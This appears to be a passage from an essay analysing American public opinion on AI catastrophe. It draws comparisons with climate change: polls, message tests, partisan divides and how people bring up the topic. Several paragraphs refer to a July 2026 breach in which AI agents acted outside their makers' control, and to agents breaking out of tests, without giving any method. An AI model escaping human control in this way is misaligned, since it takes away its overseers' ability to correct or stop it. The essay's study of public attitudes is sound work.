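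Beliefs about what caused extreme weather may matter more than whether people lived through it. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* reports that people who blamed climate change for extreme weather paid more attention to information about carbon emissions, while actual exposure was not significantly associated with attention. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* links the same belief to support for climate policy. In the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025), Oceania had the highest share of people who had recently been through an extreme event, but South Americans were the most likely to call climate change a very serious threat. The university suggests that media coverage, political leadership and culture strongly influence how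 people interpret what they experience.

If living through a flood barely changes what people believe about climate change, then never having felt any effects from AI shouldn't make people much harder to persuade about its risks. They still lack an easy way to bring the subject up, which none of these belief studies measured.

### A breach that people only read about

The nearest AI equivalent of a disaster was the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. It resembled an AI catastrophe more closely than most events in AI news do, because AI systems had acted outside their makers' control. Nobody disputed that AI agents had done it, so scientists weren't needed to establish the cause. But hardly anyone outside the companies involved felt any effect, so most people could learn of the breach only from the news, whereas people in a flooded town experience the flood directly.

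Two national polls, one from before the breach and one from after it, allow a rough comparison. The first, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is based on interviews with 1,397 adults in March. The second, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 30 September, after what the pollsters call recent warnings about rogue AI agents. In both, the pollsters asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, as they had in April 2025.

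| Poll | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The two-point fall after March is well within the margin of error, which was 3.3 points for the March poll alone. The large change came in the 11 months before March, so the breach cannot explain it.

The breach may still have affected some people. The question is about daily life, and a person who has begun to fear that AI will escape human control may still expect it to be useful at work next week. A question about human survival would have been a better test. The September poll had one, on which 73% were at least somewhat concerned, but the March release reports no such question. The effect may also have been brief. If it faded as quickly as the effect of extreme heat did in Britain, a poll in late September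 would have caught only the end of it.

In September the pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. People chose humans by 52% to 33%, even though the most prominent AI incident of the summer had involved agents acting on their own. Again there is no earlier figure, so the breach may have raised the share who chose AI agents.

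Neither poll asked whether people had discussed the breach. Counts of web searches and news stories from July to September 2026 would show when attention peaked and how fast it fell, though people can search for something without talking about it. Trippenbach and colleagues examined search data up to autumn 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that year. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as news stories linked the suicides of young people to chatbots.

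Almost none of the people searching can have been through such a loss themselves. They had read about it, as people later read about Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the difference by how easily a reader can picture the event and relate it to her own life. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but few people can picture themselves in Hugging Face's position. A cue may therefore work even if the listener hasn't experienced the event, as long as she can imagine it happening to someone she loves. This fits Sinclair and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to share climate news when it seemed relevant to people they knew.

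The researchers raise a possible counterexample. *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, got Americans' attention in 1983, although no such war had happened. They reply that people knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But most of them were in Europe and Asia, and few American viewers can have seen a bombed city. For many viewers, the film itself must have made the danger easy to picture. A good film about AI might do the same, though Trippenbach and colleagues worry that science fiction has already taught audiences to associate AI with killer robots.

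### Lost work, data centres and fake videos

AI does affect people's lives in other ways, and these effects are the closest equivalent to extreme weather. In the March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Among people with jobs, 30% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own obsolete, up from 21%. Both shares rose over the same months as the share expecting more harm than good from AI. That is consistent with everyday worries about AI changing opinion more than dramatic news does, but two polls cannot show that one rise caused the other.

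Most of this is still anticipation. Someone who fears losing her job next year has not yet experienced anything like a flooded basement. Job loss is also harder to mention than weather. Heat is nobody's fault and affects everyone on the street, but a man who has just been replaced may not want his relatives to bring it up. The people in Boudet's study who kept quiet about climate change after a disaster had a similar reason. The job market in general is easier to talk about, and by March even many people with secure jobs had a view on it.

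A data centre is more like weather, because a whole town shares it. Americans opposed having one built in their community by 65% to 24%. When pollsters gave the opponents a list of possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list had no option about what the computers would do, so opponents who feared AI itself could not choose that as a reason. But the three complaints would apply equally to an aluminium smelter, and a town could hold a long, angry meeting about a data centre without discussing whether AI is dangerous.

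Many people have also been fooled by AI. In the same poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. That experience is personal and slightly embarrassing, and it makes a good story. It could lead a family to talk about how quickly the technology is improving, or about which relatives are easily fooled.

None of these AI incidents resembles an AI catastrophe as closely as a heatwave resembles climate change. A heatwave is a small instance of the danger itself, and further warming will bring more of them. When a company replaces a clerk with software, the software is doing what its owners wanted, so the replacement is not evidence about systems that humans cannot stop. A chatbot that harms a child is a closer match, because its makers presumably did not intend the harm and did not prevent it. AI is therefore a difficult topic because the incident that most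 resembled a loss of control affected almost nobody's daily life, and the effects people can see around them mostly don't resemble one.

### What the message test measured

The test by Trippenbach and colleagues offers some guidance for campaigners who have to choose among these subjects. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction). In October 2025, they showed each participant 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

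Messages about jobs scored highest, but messages about children did well most consistently. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This kind of test produces a ranking, not absolute scores. A person who finds a message about extinction quite alarming will still mark it as the least compelling if the other three alarm her more. The results also depend on a few individual messages. One about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have scored around zero. Other messages about extinction might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

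The existential-risk theme also covers only part of AI catastrophe. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, though the researchers describe the engagement as modest. World tensions may have helped those messages. Speakers who want to discuss catastrophe without starting from extinction could still talk about these weapons first, which fits the September finding that Americans worry most about people using AI to do harm.

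The main limitation is that the researchers asked what would make people act, not what they would talk about. People might sign a petition about a subject they wouldn't want to raise with their parents, and the reverse is also possible. The focus groups show how loosely worry and action can be connected. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks that way might talk about AI and work for an hour, but the conversation would be about retraining rather than political action.

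Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that messages about extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they took these ideas from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI. The Harvard audience shows that people do not always turn away, but its members had chosen to come. The test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face breach, and nobody seems to have repeated it since.

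### Whether nearer harms open the subject or replace it

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children, hoping that concern will spread to other AI risks. They compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually grew into one political cause. They also argue that the same rules can serve several purposes. If parents' fears for their children lead a government to require companies to test chatbots before release and admit independent auditors, it could later use those powers against catastrophic risks.

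They admit that this could fail. Politicians might set an age limit for chatbots, parents might be satisfied, and nothing more would follow, even though an age limit wouldn't address agents that break out of a test.

The communities that Boudet's team studied give some support to the pessimists. After their disasters, towns bought snowplows, built tornado-safe rooms and changed their land-use rules. Giordono and colleagues found that they did so whether or not they had discussed climate change, and that few made new plans to cut emissions. A town has good reason to act this way, since a safe room protects its own residents and cutting its emissions barely affects the next tornado. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a worker who retrains or a parent who takes away a child's phone protects their own household but barely affects the wider risk.

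However, when the team surveyed 1,756 residents in ten of the communities, those who had been injured or lost money because of the weather were more likely to support policies against climate change, such as carbon taxes. The difference was larger among conservatives. A survey of this kind cannot prove that the harm changed their minds, but it is evidence against the claim that a near problem always displaces concern about a distant one.

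The climate studies suggest that public discussion of climate change after extreme weather depends on whether someone connects the two. Weather led to such discussion mainly where scientists were confident of the link and residents were ready to hear it. With AI, the speaker has to explain more of the connection, because a lost job or a loud data centre does not itself suggest catastrophe. Researchers could test this by asking pairs of friends to discuss AI for 15 minutes, starting each pair with one of three news stories (job losses, a chatbot that harmed a teenager, or the Hugging Face breach), and counting how many pairs bring up catastrophe unprompted. If pairs who start with job losses almost never do, campaigners who start there should expect to have to raise catastrophe themselves.

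The follow-up question may matter as much as the subject that starts the conversation. Suppose Sam's employer replaces two of his colleagues with an AI agent. If Ruth asks whether his own job is safe, they will probably spend the evening talking about his mortgage. Asking who checks what the agent does, and whether anyone in the office could stop it if it went wrong, would get them talking about control.

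## What a shorter history of concern changes

Sam has been hearing about climate change for most of his life and about AI catastrophe for perhaps three years. If Ruth tells him something new about the climate, he can weigh it against hundreds of earlier news reports and arguments. Her story about escaped AI agents may be only the fourth thing he has heard about AI catastrophe, so it could change his mind more, though the next thing he hears could change it back.

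Climate change became a public issue in the United States in the summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Gallup asked Americans in 1989 how much they worried about it and has repeated the question in most years since. Even on such an old subject, the share who worried a great deal fell from about 40% in 2007 to 25% in 2011, then rose to 45% by 2017.

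The polling record on AI is much shorter. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers one of the longer series. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021, when the series began, to 52% in June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. Their concern has not fallen back since, so general unease about AI already looks fairly durable. But this general unease includes worries about jobs and privacy, and is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

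### One question since 2023

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov began asking adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the 20,810 adults in the first poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It was 37% in March 2025 but back at 43% by the end of June (YouGov, 2025).

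The ten-point fall over 20 months is too large to be chance. YouGov took its first reading shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. News coverage of the letter may have raised concern temporarily, but nobody can check this without a reading from before the letter. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain, because two samples of about 1,100 people could differ by almost that much by chance.

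Other measures of opinion on AI have reversed too. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. But climate worry also fell by about 15 points between 2007 and 2011. Extinction concern has moved faster, but these records don't show that only new concerns fluctuate.

### What makes an opinion strong

According to research collected in Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick's *Attitude Strength* (1995), people tend to hold stronger attitudes on subjects they consider important, know a lot about or have experienced directly. The age of an issue matters only indirectly, because people have had more time to learn about an old issue and commit to a position. The claim that opinions on AI catastrophe are weak because they are new is therefore an inference from this research, and psychologists have not tested it.

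A simplified calculation shows why a new opinion should move more easily. Suppose a person's concern is the average of everything she has heard, with each item scored from 0 (reassuring) to 10 (alarming). If she has heard n items with an average of m, a new item with a score of x changes her concern by

(x − m) / (n + 1)

Suppose Sam's concern about AI catastrophe is the average score of the things he has heard about it. He has heard three, averaging 4. Ruth's story scores 8, so it raises his concern by one point, to 5. If he had already heard 39 things about climate change with the same average, an equally alarming story would raise his concern about the climate by only a tenth of a point. But if a colleague then tells him that the AI story was overblown, which scores 0, his concern about AI falls back to 4.

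People don't average this neatly, because they discount speakers they distrust and forget much of what they hear. Someone who has read nothing about AI safety may also have firm views already, from films or from a general dislike of technology companies, so the calculation would greatly overstate how easy she is to persuade.

People's limited understanding of AI suggests that their opinions about it should be weak. In August 2025, 40% of respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all, and another 5% didn't know. But more knowledge need not make people calmer. In the December 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, 13 points more than in the whole sample, though they may have overestimated their knowledge.

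The importance people give the subject is lower still. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named it. That is fewer than one in ten of those who expected extinction. Most of the voters who named AI were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

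This doesn't prove that their belief was insincere. Someone who thinks extinction is likely, but that no politician can prevent it, would have little reason to vote on the issue. The poll also predates the Hugging Face breach. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. On that view, a crisis could quickly lead people to base their vote on a belief they had barely acted on before.

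### Three polls in five weeks

Three polls from September and October 2026 show how hard it is to say how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The third, Quinnipiac University's September poll, also asked about daily life.

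| Poll | What people rated | Headline figure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | 37% almost certain or significant |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
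| ABC News, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high | 33% high |

The headline figures differ by as much as 40 points, but those in the last column differ by only five. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from where each pollster or newspaper drew the line between worried and unworried people. This comparison also depends on which answers are counted, and counting only Politico's "almost certain" group would give 17%.

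The questions also differ in subject. A person need only think disaster possible to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. Suppose Sam puts the chance of extinction at one in 20. He might well tell Quinnipiac's interviewer that he was somewhat concerned and tell Public First that the risk was moderate, but he would probably not tell ABC that it was high. He would then be counted in the 73% and the 63% but not the 33%, though his view had stayed the same.

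A person with a firm belief would still give different answers to different questions, so the three polls don't prove that opinion is unsettled. They do suggest that about a third of Americans are seriously worried, and that perhaps another third are worried enough to count in some polls but not in others. Anyone who quotes the 73% as the share of people who already expect catastrophe will underestimate how many listeners need persuading.

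Comparing two other questions gives better evidence that opinion is unsettled. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought its impact was positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. Three weeks later, ABC's respondents had to call AI good or bad for society, and 57% chose bad and 42% good. The questions were not identical, but about half of Americans seem to give an opinion on AI only when pressed. Most of that half apparently chose "good", so they may be more hopeful than the people who volunteer a view.

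### When wording matters less

Some changes of wording make little difference. YouGov's first poll, in April 2023, asked people about a pause in AI development and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before it asked about extinction. Critics objected that this would push up the result. YouGov then surveyed another 1,000 people, moved the pause question to the end, and let them answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. If people had been making up an answer on the spot, the earlier questions should have affected it more.

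In the same survey, YouGov randomly gave people one of three descriptions of the proposed pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the technology leaders' warning, and 60% when the warning came with a reply from critics. But each version had only about 330 respondents, too few to detect differences smaller than about seven points.

Naming a particular cause of extinction seems to increase concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. When it asked about causes one by one, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending humanity and found 41% concerned, although nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies. People react to a named cause because it gives them something to picture, rather than dividing an overall level of worry among the causes.

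The list of causes also shows how little "somewhat concerned" can mean. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. When YouGov later asked people to pick up to three likely causes, only 2% picked aliens.

Questions about likelihood have the same problem. Android Central reports a poll in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, nearly twice the 27% in Jain's poll. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, found that results vary between surveys and that many people have mixed feelings. A researcher who wants to know whether a conversation changed someone's mind should therefore ask exactly the same question before and after it.

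Even then, some answers will change for no reason. Philip Converse described this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, so many people changed their answers so haphazardly that he concluded they had no real opinion. Later researchers objected that vague questions can make even people with settled opinions seem to waver. To apply his method to AI catastrophe, researchers would have to ask the same people about both AI and climate change several times, then compare how much their answers fluctuated. If the AI answers fluctuated more, that would be direct evidence of weaker attitudes. The polls in this section questioned different people each time, so they cannot provide this evidence.

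### How far short messages move people

Experiments on short messages test whether people who have heard little about AI catastrophe are easy to persuade. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis ran for the Existential Risk Observatory the ten small surveys of American and Dutch adults mentioned earlier. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next century before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women's estimates rose more than men's.

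Everyone in the study saw a warning, so there was no comparison group. Participants answered the same question before and after an alarming video, in one sitting, and could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted, but pointed to earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half of this one did, the lasting rise would be about 3.4 percentage points.

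The rise of 6.8 points is close to the 6.4 points that Kestin and Soares measured after an hour-long event at Harvard. The Harvard audience started with a far higher average, about 50%, and also heard counter-arguments, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The University of Zurich's headline experiment is stronger evidence that short texts can raise fear of catastrophe, because it compared people who had read different headlines. A search found no AI message experiments from 2025 or 2026 that questioned people again weeks later. The claim that concern about AI fades sooner therefore depends mainly on the dip in YouGov's polls.

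Climate researchers have tested messages on a much larger scale. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The most successful one strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3%. This looks small beside Georgiadis's result, but the climate study had a comparison group, and many of its participants already believed in climate change so firmly that their belief could not increase much. It also measured belief in a present fact, while Georgiadis's study asked people to estimate the chance of a future event. The two results are consistent with the idea that opinions about AI change more easily, but they don't support it strongly.

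There is better evidence on how long the effects of climate messages last. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022, *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes*) gave people articles about climate change and surveyed them again over several rounds. Science coverage made their beliefs more accurate at first, but this improvement soon faded, and more of it was lost among people who later read sceptical opinion pieces. If the effect of a single article fades on a subject Americans have discussed since 1988, there is no reason to expect it to last longer on AI.

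The effect of a conversation may last longer than that of an article, because Sam will see Ruth again. She can return to the subject in a month, and her worry may remind him of it. The calculation about averages gives her a reason to do so. After one alarming story, the next reassurance could still change Sam's opinion of AI, but each further conversation, from either side, reduces the effect of the next. An advocate who reaches people early has an advantage only if she keeps talking to them or nobody else does.

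### Whether concern about climate leaves room for AI

AI may also have to compete with climate change for people's concern. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 52% were concerned about climate change as a cause of extinction and 46% about AI. In an August 2025 survey, 34% picked climate change as one of the most likely causes of extinction and 16% picked AI. AI fell much further behind when respondents had to choose among dangers than when they could rate every one as worrying.

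The limit of three choices does not fully explain this. The shares for all the causes on the list add up to 208%, and 90% of people gave an answer, so those who answered picked about 2.3 causes each. Many of them could have added AI without giving up climate change and did not. Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to pick climate change (49% against 26%), but they were also more likely to pick AI (21% against 11%). If worry about one danger crowded out worry about the other, the younger group should have picked AI less often. These are averages for whole age groups, however, and the young people who picked AI may not have been the ones who picked climate change.

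Some people do cite one danger as a reason not to attend to the other. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans whether they agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on extinction from AI, and asked those who disagreed why. Just over a third of those who disagreed wrote that other priorities mattered more, the most common reason. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people, by 43% to 28%. Many of the people who gave it named climate change, although the statement did not mention it.

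The statement may have prompted the comparison. Because it set AI beside nuclear war, a person who thought AI less urgent had to disagree with it, even if she wanted strict safety rules for AI. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, and "other things matter more" is an easy reason to write on a survey. About 31% of the sample disagreed with the statement, and only about 11% of the sample disagreed and named other priorities.

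Competition of this kind probably depends on how a speaker introduces the subject. If Ruth tells a friend who campaigns on climate that AI is the greatest danger facing humanity, she is asking her friend to demote a cause the friend has worked on for years. If she talks about what happened at Hugging Face and asks who should check AI companies' tests, her friend doesn't have to rank the two causes. Most families also have time to discuss both, since Keskintürk and colleagues found that people discuss an average public issue on only about seven days a year.

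### Whether climate talk is practice for AI talk

Decades of talking about climate change might even have prepared many people to talk about AI risk. Someone who has spent ten years raising climate change with reluctant relatives has learned how to bring up a frightening subject without spoiling a meal, and when to drop it. They may also be used to the idea that companies can create a danger for everyone, and that ordinary people can ask governments to act on it.

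Some evidence is consistent with this. People who often discuss one public issue tend to discuss others too, but that may be because they are sociable and interested in politics, not because discussing one issue prepared them for another. Geiger and colleagues found that students dreaded a subject less after discussing it, but they asked the students about the same subject again, so the study doesn't show that spending an hour discussing climate makes it any easier to discuss AI.

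Confidence in handling tense conversations seems most likely to carry over to conversations about AI, since it depends little on the subject. Experience explaining climate change may carry over badly. People practised in discussing climate change are used to answering objections by saying that nearly all scientists agree, which they cannot say about AI, and they have less experience discussing a danger whose size nobody knows. An experiment could have some volunteers practise talking about climate change, others practise talking about AI, and others do neither, then count how many in each group raised AI catastrophe with a relative over the next month.

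## Party division over climate and over AI

Americans who have practised talking about climate change have done so on a subject that divides the two parties. In March 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought rising temperatures were due mainly to human pollution, a gap of 62 points, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The party gaps on AI catastrophe are much smaller but may grow. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and linked it to climate change.

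### How climate became a party issue

Both parties once supported protecting the environment. Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, recalls that Republicans took pride in Theodore Roosevelt's national parks, while Democrats took pride in Franklin Roosevelt's soil conservation. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, worked with a Democratic Congress on some of the country's most important environmental laws.

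In 1997, nine years after Hansen's testimony, Republicans and Democrats were still almost equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. The table also includes Gallup's figures on the cause of warming, including some that the Sightline Institute quotes.

| Statement | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of global warming have begun | 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
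| Effects of global warming have begun | 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| Effects of global warming have begun | 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |
| Humans are the main cause | 2001 | 52% | 72% | 20 |
| Humans are the main cause | 2003 | 52% | 68% | 16 |
| Humans are the main cause | 2008 | 42% | 73% | 31 |
| Humans are the main cause | 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 |

Both parties' views on climate changed, though people often describe this history as Republicans turning against climate science. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought the effects of global warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the Republican share fell by six. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 34% to 59%. The parties moved apart even though the scientific consensus grew stronger over the same years and the IPCC's reports received wide publicity.

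The parties also moved apart on environmental problems other than climate. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar patterns of division in people's concern about these problems. The cause is therefore unlikely to be something specific to climate, such as the difficulty of the science.

The division has since lasted through several changes of president. Pew, which offers more possible answers than Gallup when it asks about the cause of warming, found a gap of 54 points in March 2026. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026). The gap on policy is just as wide. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal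 government to do more about climate change, and that this gap has been at least 51 points for a decade.

Younger Republicans are less sceptical about climate change than older ones. About four in ten of those under 30 told Pew that humans were the main cause, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between the parties could narrow as younger Republicans replace their elders, unless they change their minds as they age.

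### Whether party leaders caused the split

The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright attributed the growing gap to "party sorting", a term they used for two processes, according to The Society Pages. People may choose the party that already shares their view of climate change, or they may follow party cues and adopt their leaders' view. If a million Republicans who worried about warming became Democrats, and a million Democrats who doubted it became Republicans, the gap would grow without anyone changing their mind about the climate. Gallup questions different people each year, so its polls cannot separate the two processes.

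Before the 2008 election, Dunlap and McCright thought party cues might shift opinion on climate change. John McCain, the Republican candidate, accepted that humans were warming the planet. According to Science News' *(Political) party animals*, they thought his victory might be the best chance of winning over sceptics, whereas Republicans might resist if Barack Obama won and used climate science to justify costly policies. Obama won, and the share of all Americans who blamed human activity for warming fell to 50% in 2010, the lowest in Gallup's series. This fits the prediction, but a deep recession had also just given people other things to worry about.

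In 2008, Obama and McCain both supported a mandatory cap on carbon emissions, yet their parties' voters were already 35 points apart on whether the effects of warming had begun. One possible reason is that Republican voters were listening to other leaders. Dunlap and McCright, quoted at the time in Begley's *GOP vs. Dems*, considered McCain much closer to Obama than to almost all Republicans in Congress. The Society Pages' *Are warming temperatures a scientific consensus or hoax* (2016) claims instead that most Republican politicians supported climate policy in 2008. If Dunlap and McCright were right, McCain alone may not have been able to outweigh hundreds of other politicians in his party.

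Differences by education are better evidence for party cues. In Pew's 2026 survey, 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree thought warming was mostly due to humans, compared with 63% of Democrats who had not gone beyond high school. Among Republicans, the share was around one in five at every level of education. The most educated Republicans were also the most likely to blame natural patterns (48%, against 29% of the least educated). Two polls in swing states in 2011 found much the same, with Republicans and Democrats who knew little about climate change holding similar views. If education only taught people the science, belief in human causes should rise with education in both parties. Educated people probably follow politics more closely and so know better what their party thinks. They may also be better at finding arguments for what they already believe.

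In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (2024), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, looks for lessons in this history. The American division over the environment is unusual, so something about American politics must have contributed to it, in addition to the subject itself. Heninger therefore questions the common feeling that the environment was bound to become a left-wing cause.

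Heninger also considers whether the division helped the environmental movement, perhaps by attracting journalists to a problem the public would otherwise never have heard about. He finds in *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* (2024) that as partisanship rose, public support stayed flat or fell, Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and presidents' actions fluctuated. Partisanship may not have caused these trends, since nobody can observe the same decades without it and the most popular laws may have come first. Still, his history gives AI campaigners little reason to want one party to adopt their cause.

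### How the parties changed places on AI

Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) break down Pew's series on concern about AI in daily life by party. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were mainly concerned, and the Republican share was higher. In 2023, the shares were 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. By June 2025, they were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

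The parties reached that equality by moving in opposite directions, and several polls since then have found Democrats more worried. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) still found almost no difference, with 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats seeing some risk to society. But those figures include everyone who considered AI at least "somewhat" risky, so they could hide a difference in how worried the two parties were.

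The size of the partisan gap over human extinction from AI depends on which level of risk is counted. Politico's September poll sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote, so non-voters are on neither side. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and a further 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk. The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October sorted people by party instead. In ABC's report, carried by The Pulse of NH, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

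The party gap in the October poll is 16 points. In a 2023 poll of voters, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. The polls' questions differ too much to measure how the gap changed, but Republicans were no less worried than Democrats in 2023.

### Fear, policy and trust in companies

A person can fear AI without wanting a pause, or want strict rules while admiring AI companies, so the table shows answers on each attitude separately, next to the closest climate question where there is one. Rows with an asterisk compare people by their 2024 vote.

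| Answer | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity* | September 2026 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Almost certain or significant risk of this* | September 2026 | 34% | 43% | 9 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | October 2026 | 24% | 40% | 16 |
| Global warming will threaten my way of life | March 2026 | 12% | 68% | 56 |
| AI development should pause* | September 2026 | 44% | 58% | 14 |
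| Government does too little to regulate AI | October 2026 | 54% | 80% | 26 |
| Government should do more about climate | March 2026 | 31% | 87% | 56 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies on AI | February 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 |

The party gap on AI regulation is nearly half the size of the gap on climate. However, most Republicans want more regulation of AI, while most do not want more federal action on climate. A Democrat who asks a Republican relative whether the government should supervise AI companies more closely is more likely than not to hear yes.

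Other polls on regulation agree closely with ABC's. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found last spring that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, and 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said it should. Offering self-regulation as the alternative may explain the higher Republican share.

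Reports of this agreement sometimes overstate it. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* claims that the party gap on AI regulation is close to nothing, compared with 65 to 76 points on most issues. Those larger figures come from a different question, about whether Kamala Harris would have handled each issue better than Trump has. The gap for AI on that question was 65 points, the smallest of any issue in the survey but still larger than Gallup's gap on the cause of global warming.

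ABC's question about Trump's handling of AI had a similar result. About six in ten Republicans identify with Trump's MAGA movement, and 80% of them approved, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Overall, about 68% of Republicans approved. Among Democrats, 92% disapproved, so at most 8% approved, a gap of about 60 points. When a question is about the president, AI therefore already divides Americans as much as climate does.

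Republicans and Democrats also trust different regulators. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. The European Union was trusted by 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans. People who agree that AI companies should be supervised may therefore still disagree about who should supervise them.

### Which companies each party trusts

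Republicans and Democrats have only recently begun to differ in how much they trust companies with AI. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, the Republican share had fallen to 53% and the Democratic share had risen to 65%.

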